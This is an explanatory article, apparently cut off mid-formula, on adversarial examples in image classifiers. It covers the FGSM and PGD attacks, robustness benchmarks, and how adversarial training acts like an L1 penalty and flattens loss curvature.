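# Adversarial training with FGSM examples: how it smooths the decision boundary and where its protection ends

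## What are adversarial examples, and how does FGSM find them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model mislabel it. In the best-known case, a model labels an altered photograph of a panda "gibbon", though people still see the same panda. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of the oldest ways to produce such inputs, and it takes little computation. Adversarial training adds these inputs to the training data with their correct labels, to help the model resist them. Most research on FGSM and adversarial training concerns image classifiers.

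An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and outputs a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10, the main dataset used in this research, contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ship, frog and horse. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. (The literature loosely calls each of these numbers a pixel.) We can think of each picture as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, which the classifier divides into regions with different labels. The decision boundary is where the answer changes from one class to another. An adversarial example lies close to a natural picture but on the wrong side of that boundary.

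The loss measures how badly the classifier does on one labelled picture. The usual choice, cross-entropy, turns the classifier's scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which is a list of slopes, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Backpropagation also gives the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has 3,072 slopes, each showing how fast the loss would rise if one pixel value rose a little. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use these slopes to change the picture in a way that raises the loss.

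### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) examined a rarely questioned assumption in computer vision, that a good classifier gives the same answer for two pictures nobody can tell apart. For a picture x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean distance, that would make the network assign that label to x + r. Finding the smallest change exactly is too hard, so they used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label. They adjusted the weighting until r was just large enough to produce the wrong label.

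The search succeeded for every picture tested, on every network. AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, labelled a random selection of pictures "ostrich" after they were altered in ways that are hard to see.

Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. The digits were barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, so fragility to noise in general could not explain why adversarial examples work.

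Perturbations computed for one network could also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Test digits altered to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the distortion to a standard deviation of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, while the rate for noise of that size was still only 2.8%. The weakness therefore did not come only from the accidents of one training run. They guessed that adversarial inputs form "pockets" of very low probability that random sampling almost never hits, even though they lie near virtually every natural picture.

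### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS was slow, and a year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced it with a formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They also limited the largest change to any single pixel, called the L-infinity norm of the change, instead of its Euclidean length. They chose this norm because an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that precision, however many pixels they affect. The limit is called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). Each pixel may move up or down by at most ε independently of the others, so the allowed set is a box around the picture.

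Write g for the input gradient, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. Close to the picture x, the loss behaves roughly like a straight line in every direction:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker's aim is to make the right-hand side as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and +ε. Since the budget limits each pixel separately, one can maximise each term separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the whole budget, which contributes ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore ε times the sign of the gradient:

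x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights and y for the correct label. No point in the box raises the linearised loss more than the one FGSM picks. FGSM ignores the size of each slope, so a pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, and the result sits at a corner of the box unless some slope is exactly zero. The whole attack takes one pass of backpropagation.

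For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the formula gives exactly the most damaging perturbation in the box, because the true loss always rises with the linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on FGSM digits with ε = 0.25. That is a large perturbation, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white and people can still read them.

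FGSM is only an approximation for deep networks, but it worked nearly as well on them. At the same budget, a maxout network (a type popular at the time) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changing the panda image's classification to "gibbon" took an ε of only 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this success that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, and that linearity in a space of many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. Earlier guesses had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

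Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n weights with average magnitude m, changing every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × n. The increase is therefore proportional to the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 pixel values. Suppose every weight has size m = 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one pixel value by ε then shifts the score by about 0.0003, and 3,072 such shifts in the same direction add up to about 0.96. If the changes have random signs instead, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is ε × m × √n, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. If an image's score is 0.5 on the correct side of the boundary, the aligned perturbation moves it across, while random signs would have to produce a shift of nearly thirty standard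 deviations. This is why a classifier can be right on an image with heavy random noise and wrong on one with a faint aligned perturbation.

Designers build deep networks from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges of input because such parts are easier to train, though the networks as a whole are not linear. According to lecture notes from MIT, a network made of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero, is a piecewise linear function of its input.

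The theory drew criticism early on. A shift of 0.96 matters only if natural images lie within 0.96 of the decision boundary, and the formula doesn't determine that distance, which may also grow with the number of pixels. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the formal argument unconvincing and describes classes of images on which linear models are not vulnerable to adversarial examples. It proposes instead that natural images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and that adversarial examples appear where the decision boundary cuts through that sheet and lies close to it.

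Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that adversarial examples may be caused by superposition, in which a network packs more features into its internal representation than the representation has dimensions. In toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) links this to the older idea that models rely on patterns that predict the label well on ordinary data but do not survive small perturbations, though it still treats the origin of adversarial examples as an open question. FGSM works whatever the cause, as long as the loss is close to linear across the box of allowed perturbations.

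### Many small steps

That condition can fail. FGSM uses the slopes at the natural picture and then jumps to a corner of the box. If the slopes change between the two, the model may still classify the picture at that corner correctly, even though the box contains an adversarial example elsewhere.

The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and look at the slopes again after each one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this as the "basic iterative method", with steps of one brightness level out of 255. The version that became standard is projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it. It runs as follows:

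1. Start at a random point inside the box around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

In their CIFAR-10 training runs, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of two brightness levels each, with a budget of eight levels. Four steps can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the box, so the attack has extra steps to change direction when the gradient does.

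The same paper supplied the formula that now frames the whole subject. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Robust training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the model's loss the most (the inner maximum), and the trainer adjusts the weights to make that maximum loss as small as possible (the outer minimum). If the inner maximum is small enough for a given picture, no allowed perturbation of that picture can fool the model. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, but FGSM estimates it in one step and PGD in several. Training on FGSM or PGD examples uses the corresponding estimate in place of the true maximum.

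To test how close PGD comes to the highest possible loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were almost equal, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist that gradient methods do not find. Even a long search that finds no such points cannot rule them out.

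### Threat models and robust accuracy

Any claim about robustness assumes a threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the model, including its weights, and so can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

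A transfer attack is often enough for black-box attackers. They compute adversarial examples on their own model and use them against the target, relying on the effect seen in the split-MNIST experiment. They don't need the target's training data. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to train a substitute model on the labels the target returns for inputs the attacker chooses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models and the data.

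Commercial systems remain vulnerable to adversarial images. In October 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reported an average success rate of 66.7% for transferred images against five closed models that accept images. Three were from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, one was from Anthropic and one was from Google.

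The standard measure of a defence is robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers attack the network and count the inputs it still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack might have found more failures. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the attack and the perturbation budget are reported with it. The table shows how much the figure varies for a single CIFAR-10 network, which Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples with a budget of eight brightness levels.

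| Attack | Model on which the attacker computes it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on natural images only | 86.0% |

Someone who tested this network only with examples from the ordinary copy would have thought it almost immune.

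### AutoAttack and the 8/255 benchmark

Even white-box PGD can make a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this partly to PGD's fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the correct class, the gradient of that loss shrinks towards zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can therefore leave PGD without a usable gradient, even though the network's answers stay the same. This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them.

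Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that survived the ones before:

- Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD again, with a loss that stays the same when someone rescales the scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients at all.

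Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 track sets ε at 8/255, so an attack may change each colour value by at most 8 on its 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the range. This setting is still common. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, uses it. Of the 98 models from this track in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust labels 93.6% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on unaltered pictures.

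A change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what a picture shows, although researchers chose that size on the understanding that it never would. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the pictures that AutoAttack had used to fool their best model. From this small study they estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label, which would put human accuracy on the benchmark near 90%.

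## What does training on FGSM examples change in a classifier?

FGSM training uses two versions of every training image: the original and a copy that FGSM has perturbed against the current weights. Both carry the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the objective as a weighted average of two losses:

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the loss on the perturbed copy. They set α to 0.5 in all their experiments and tried no other value, because this first guess worked well enough. One training step runs as follows:

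1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Make an FGSM copy of each image, using the current weights.
3. Compute the mixed loss on the originals and the perturbed copies.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, treating the copies as ordinary fixed images.

This takes about two passes of backpropagation per step instead of one, since the pass over the clean images also supplies the input gradient.

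Step 4 is a simplification because changing the weights also changes the perturbation. Gradient descent cannot account for this change, since the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbations that vary smoothly with the weights, such as a multiple of the gradient itself. These helped much less, perhaps because the resulting examples are easier to classify.

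### Fixed and regenerated examples

A simpler scheme is to generate adversarial examples once, add them to the training set and retrain. Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, did this with a network that looks for breast cancer in tissue images, retraining only its final layers. The retrained network resisted 90% of the existing adversarial examples, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly, from 85.1% to 84.3%. However, the researchers could produce new adversarial examples against it without much difficulty.

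Training on a fixed set of adversarial examples can leave a network less robust than ordinary training does. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained small neural networks to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. Without an attack, ordinary training, training with a fixed adversarial set and training with regenerated examples all scored between 77% and 79%. They then attacked each trained network with PGD, which could change six numerical features by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Balanced accuracy fell to 62.8% for the ordinary network, 74.2% for the one trained on regenerated examples and 4.5% for the one trained on the fixed set.

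Rivas and Frank used PGD for training too, but the likely reason for the collapse applies equally to FGSM. An attack on a frozen model tends to move high earners' records in one direction and low earners' records in the other, so a new network trained on them can learn to predict the label from the direction of the perturbation. A fresh attack then only has to reverse that direction to fool the network. When the attack is computed from the network's current weights, the direction changes as soon as the network starts to rely on it.

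In the first adversarial training scheme, Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and continuously replaced a random part of it with new ones. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2% on MNIST, against 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights). They saw this gain only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's inner layers. FGSM later made attacks fast enough to generate a new adversarial example each time an image comes up in training.

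### Logistic regression, where the effect is exact

Logistic regression shows exactly what the new loss rewards. The label y is +1 or −1, and the model's score for an input x is w·x + b, where w is the list of weights. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the model classifies the input correctly, and the standard loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The input gradient of this loss is a negative multiple of y·w, so FGSM changes the input by −ε · y · sign(w). Putting this into the margin gives

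y(w·(x − ε · y · sign(w)) + b) = m − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = m − ε‖w‖₁

because y² = 1 and multiplying each weight by its own sign gives its absolute value. The sum ‖w‖₁ is called the L1 norm of the weights. Training on the FGSM examples therefore means minimising the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)). Since FGSM is exact here, extra attack steps gain nothing. Rivas and Frank saw this in their census data, where FGSM and PGD reduced an ordinary logistic regression to the same balanced accuracy, 64.12%.

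The table compares three choices of weights for the input x = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) with label +1, using b = 0 and ε = 0.25.

| Weights | Clean margin | ‖w‖₁ | Margin after FGSM | Loss after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0.5) | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.075 | 0.656 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.45 | 0.493 |
| (3, 0, 0.5) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 0.525 | 0.465 |

With the weights in the first row, FGSM moves the input to (0.15, 0.45, 0.15), which the model barely classifies correctly. The second and third features contribute −0.2 and +0.2 to the clean margin, so they cancel out. Setting both weights to zero, as in the second row, leaves the clean margin at 1.2 and the clean loss at 0.263, but the attack then reduces the margin by 0.375 less. Adversarial training therefore favors the second row on this input, while ordinary training does not, because the clean loss is the same for both rows.

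The third row shows that the strength of a feature matters, not the size of its weight. The third feature has a value of 0.4, so it still helps after the attacker subtracts ε = 0.25. In general, moving a weight away from zero lowers the adversarial loss only if the feature's average push towards the correct label is larger than ε. (The average counts an example more heavily the worse the model does on it under attack.) Ordinary training can use a feature with any average push above zero. Adversarial training therefore tends to drop features that are weak compared with ε, even if they are useful on clean data.

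### How this differs from weight decay

L1 weight decay also pushes weights towards zero, by adding λ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Its pull on each non-zero weight is always λ. In adversarial logistic regression, the L1 norm is subtracted from the margin inside the loss, so the pull from each example shrinks as that example's margin under attack grows. With ε = 0.25, the pull is 0.12 when the attacked margin is 0.075, but only 0.0017 when it is 5. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the penalty starts to disappear once the model is confident enough. If the model cannot fit the data well, the penalty stays and makes the fit worse.

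Weight decay also overestimates what an attacker can do to a model with many classes or layers. It treats each class score as if the attacker could perturb it separately, though one perturbation can rarely align with the weights of every class. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. With L1 weight decay on the first layer, training error stayed above 5% even with a coefficient as small as 0.0025, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

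Although the penalty fades, it still determines which features the model finally uses. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) covers data that a linear model can classify correctly under every allowed perturbation. It proves that gradient descent with any constant step size turns the weights towards the direction that maximizes the smallest margin under attack, for weights of a given Euclidean length. Earlier proofs needed step sizes exponentially small in the number of dimensions, which nobody uses in practice.

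One of Feng and Paudice's constructions is an extreme version of the example above, with a single input that has one feature of size 2 and a huge number of features smaller than the budget. The best direction puts all the weight on the large feature, while ordinary training would weight every feature in proportion to its size. Training can take very long to reach the best direction, because gradient steps carry the small weights back and forth across zero, and the loss still rises from time to time however long training runs. For any number of steps, they can construct a dataset of this kind on which the loss remains above a fixed level. The linear theory therefore describes the limit of training, and a real run may stop some way short of it.

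Linear regression behaves similarly. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) showed that the worst-case squared error on an example is (|y − x·β| + ε‖β‖₁)², where β is the list of coefficients. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, adversarial training gave almost the same solutions as the Lasso, a standard method that adds an L1 penalty and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If the budget ε is large enough, all the coefficients become zero and the model ignores its input.

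When a linear model has more coefficients than data points, many solutions usually fit the training data perfectly. For every budget below a certain threshold, adversarial training produces the same solution, the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm. A small budget therefore changes which perfect fit the model learns without reducing its training accuracy.

### Deep networks and the input gradient

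A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so it can become less sensitive only by shrinking its weights. A deep network can in principle be nearly flat around each training image and change its answer between them. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is clearly useful only for models this flexible. The results of Rivas and Frank fit that view, though their logistic regression also benefited. Training on regenerated examples raised its balanced accuracy by 7.8 points under attack and lowered it by 2.4 points on clean data. Their small neural network gained 11.5 points under attack and lost 0.7 on clean data.

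Deep networks allow no exact formula for the worst case, but the straight-line approximation behind FGSM gives a rough one. With g again standing for the input gradient, FGSM adds ε|gᵢ| per pixel, so

L(x + ε · sign(g)) ≈ L(x) + ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = L(x) + ε‖g‖₁

Averaging this with the clean loss, as the mixed objective does with α = 0.5, gives

½L(x) + ½(L(x) + ε‖g‖₁) = L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁

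Training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples is approximately ordinary training plus a penalty on the L1 norm of the input gradient. The penalty flattens the loss around each training image, so small changes to the pixels raise it less. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) stated this equivalence in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* and tested it on CIFAR-10. They trained one network design either with adversarial examples or with the gradient penalty added directly to the loss, each at many strengths. At matching strengths, the two methods gave nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. Training on PGD examples also gave similar results.

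Those tests are good evidence for small perturbations. The attack used to measure vulnerability could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the 8/255 limit that later became standard.

The approximation gets worse as the budget grows. The first term it leaves out is ½ε² · sᵀHs, where s is the sign of the gradient and H is the Hessian, which measures how fast each slope changes as each pixel changes. This term grows with the square of ε, so it can outweigh the linear term when the budget is large or the loss curves sharply. In the logistic regression example, with weights (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.25, the linear formula predicts a loss of 0.524 after the attack, but the true loss is 0.656. With ε = 0.025, it predicts 0.289 and the true loss is 0.290, so cutting the budget tenfold reduces the error about a hundredfold.

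In logistic regression, the sign of the gradient still points to the worst corner of the box of allowed perturbations, so only the size of the estimate is wrong. In a deep network, the curvature of the loss can make the direction wrong too, and training on the FGSM example then does not directly reduce a higher loss elsewhere in the box. How much adversarial training reduces this curvature and how much it reduces the slope are separate questions.

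The penalty also applies only at the training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats a related warning that explicit gradient penalties constrain the model only very near the training examples. FGSM training constrains the model somewhat farther from them, because it computes the loss at a point where every pixel has been shifted by ε.

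### Fewer features in non-linear models

Recent theory suggests that the preference for a few strong features carries over to simple neural networks. Adversarially trained image classifiers have sparse input gradients, with slopes close to zero for most pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) studies this in networks with one hidden layer, using an objective that is identical to adversarial training for one particular loss and closely resembles it for others.

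In their main theorem, the amount of data and the number of hidden units grow without limit while the budget shrinks to zero at a matching rate. The trained networks then approach a classifier with the lowest achievable loss. If several classifiers achieve it, training selects one that minimises the average L1 norm of the input gradient plus a measure of complexity. For a linear classifier, the quantity minimised is the L1 norm of the weights plus a multiple of their Euclidean length. L1 penalties tend to produce exact zeros, which would explain the sparse gradients. The theorem covers only vanishing budgets and solutions close to the true minimum, so it does not establish that a deep network trained at 8/255 behaves this way. However, experiments by Lunk and colleagues show lower and sparser gradients after adversarial training.

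*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* shows the selection of features directly in a toy experiment. The data had 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, and the strong ones were 30 times as large. Small networks learned to reproduce their input, with a loss that weighted clean and attacked data equally. Like FGSM, the attack took one gradient step, but it limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings tested, while the ordinary network kept all 100 in two of them. The split was this clean partly because the data had no features of intermediate strength, which real images do have.

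### The 2014 results on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues first hoped that adversarial training would improve accuracy on ordinary digits, and it did improve slightly. A maxout network that used dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a test error of 0.94%. Adding FGSM examples to the training reduced the error to 0.84%.

They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training, with an error of 1.14%. Adversarial training lowered the error to an average of 0.782% over five runs, the best result then reported for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged. The drop from 0.94% to 0.782% is about 16 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits. Error on clean validation digits levelled off while error on adversarial ones was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop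 training.

The effect on adversarial examples was much larger. The table gives error rates on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, computed against each network.

| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| With random noise of exactly +ε or −ε per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| With random noise anywhere between −ε and +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| With FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

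The two noise rows are controls that test whether any perturbation of the same size would have worked as well. Random noise made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the direction of the FGSM perturbations. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the noisy digit is hardly more difficult to classify than the original, and sometimes it is easier. FGSM finds a difficult point within the same size limit, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues compared it to searching the noisy inputs for the hardest cases.

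The trained network still misclassified more than one in six of the attacked digits. Its confidence in these wrong answers was high, so looking for low confidence would not be enough to catch them.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested each network on adversarial examples computed on the other. The original network misclassified 40.9% of the examples computed on the FGSM-trained network. The FGSM-trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples computed on the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when the examples were computed on itself. If the loss were truly linear across the box, no example from the original network could raise it more than the trained network's own FGSM example. Yet for at least 1.7% of the test digits, the trained network must have correctly classified the corner of the box that its own gradient led to and misclassified the corner that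 the original network's gradient led to.

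## Does adversarial training smooth the decision boundary?

Adversarial training flattens both the loss and the decision boundary around natural images when the training attack takes several steps. This lower curvature explains much, but not all, of the resulting robustness. Training on single-step attacks can instead leave the loss sharply curved.

### How researchers measure smoothness

The simplest way to examine a decision boundary is to draw a slice through the space of pictures. The slice consists of the points x + a·u₁ + b·u₂, where x is a picture and u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular directions, and each point is coloured by the class the network assigns to it. This shows the true shape of the boundary in that plane, but other planes can look very different. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas et al., 2020) shows that the boundary of a single network can look strongly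 curved in one plane and almost straight in another. In a plane of two random directions, the boundary usually lies far from x, so researchers often point one of the axes straight at it.

A slice covers only two of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, while the Hessian H measures how fast the slopes of the loss change across all of them. Each eigenvalue λ of H gives the curvature along one direction. Moving a short distance t along that direction adds about ½λt² to the change in loss that the slope alone predicts. The sorted list of all 3,072 eigenvalues is the curvature profile, and for a linear loss every entry is zero.

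The full Hessian has more than nine million entries, so researchers avoid computing it. To find its effect on a direction z, they compare the gradients at two nearby points:

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

Standard numerical methods recover the eigenvalues from such products. The step h should not be too small, because the scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear and have no curvature inside a piece. A larger step crosses from one piece to another and picks up the changes in slope that an attacker would meet.

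### Before and after fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used both methods on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. They trained it normally on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They then trained it further on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Starting from a trained network helped them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training.

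These examples came from DeepFool, not FGSM. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. It repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary until the label changes, recomputing the gradient at each step, as PGD does. The results therefore show the effect of training on an iterative attack, and FGSM training may not have the same effect.

After fine-tuning, the boundary in the slices was visibly flatter and lay farther from the picture. On both datasets, the curvature profiles, averaged over 100 random test pictures, initially had a few very large eigenvalues, with the rest close to zero. Fine-tuning sharply shrank the large ones. The table gives the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attacks with a budget of 4/255.

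| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The first column shows that the ordinary network was far from linear, even within this small budget. FGSM left 38.0% of the pictures correctly classified, though PGD could find an adversarial example for nearly all of them. After fine-tuning, a twenty-step attack lowered accuracy by only about four points more than a one-step attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, because the robust network is harder to fool overall, but a simple attack on it works almost as well as a complex one. Low curvature explains this result, because an attacker gains little from recomputing slopes that hardly change across the box of allowed perturbations.

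### How curvature brings the boundary closer

To see why curvature should matter, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues considered a classifier with two classes and assumed that a slope and a curvature describe its loss well near the picture. Let c be the loss gap, meaning how much the loss must rise before the answer changes. Let ‖g‖ be the Euclidean length of the input gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which they assume is not negative. Moving a distance r then raises the loss by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives a lower bound on the smallest perturbation r* that fools the classifier:

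‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖ / ν) · (√(1 + 2νc / ‖g‖²) − 1)

An upper bound has the same form but replaces ‖g‖ with the part of the gradient along the direction of greatest curvature. If the gradient points in that direction, the two bounds are equal and give the true distance. The table shows this case for a loss gap of 1, in arbitrary units.

| Curvature ν | Distance if ‖g‖ = 1 | Distance if ‖g‖ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
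| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With a gradient of length 1, reducing the curvature from 10 to 0 nearly triples the distance an attacker has to cover. Halving the gradient doubles that distance when the loss is linear but adds only about a tenth when the curvature is 10, because the slope soon steepens again. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that a defence that only makes gradients small may cause gradient masking, which can give a false sense of robustness.

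On real networks, the gradient tends to point in the direction of greatest curvature. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. With a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 1, the true distance is between 0.73 and 0.78 if the cosine is 0.90, and between 0.73 and 1.05 if it is 0.43.

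### Too linear or not linear enough?

These results seem to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that linearity is good for robustness, since robust networks have a more linear loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small slopes add up is about the size of the gradient, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how fast the gradient changes. In the table above, the linear model with ‖g‖ = 1 is the kind Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind, and an attacker can fool it at a distance of 1. The boundary would be even closer if the loss curved upwards, but a gentler slope would move it farther away while keeping the model linear. The most robust combination in the table is a small gradient that hardly changes.

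Measurements can also confuse the two quantities. Multiplying a loss function by one half halves its gradient and its Hessian but doesn't change its shape. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) point out that robust models have small gradients, which by themselves lead to small Hessians. To test whether such models are truly more linear, they propose dividing the size of the Hessian by the length of the gradient. By this standard, if fine-tuning also shrank the gradients, the curvature profiles from 2018 overstate how much straighter the loss became.

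### Penalising curvature directly

Flatter loss could be the reason that adversarial training works, or just a side effect of it. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a regulariser called CURE, for "curvature regularization", which lowers the curvature without training on any adversarial examples. It adds this penalty to the ordinary loss on clean pictures:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

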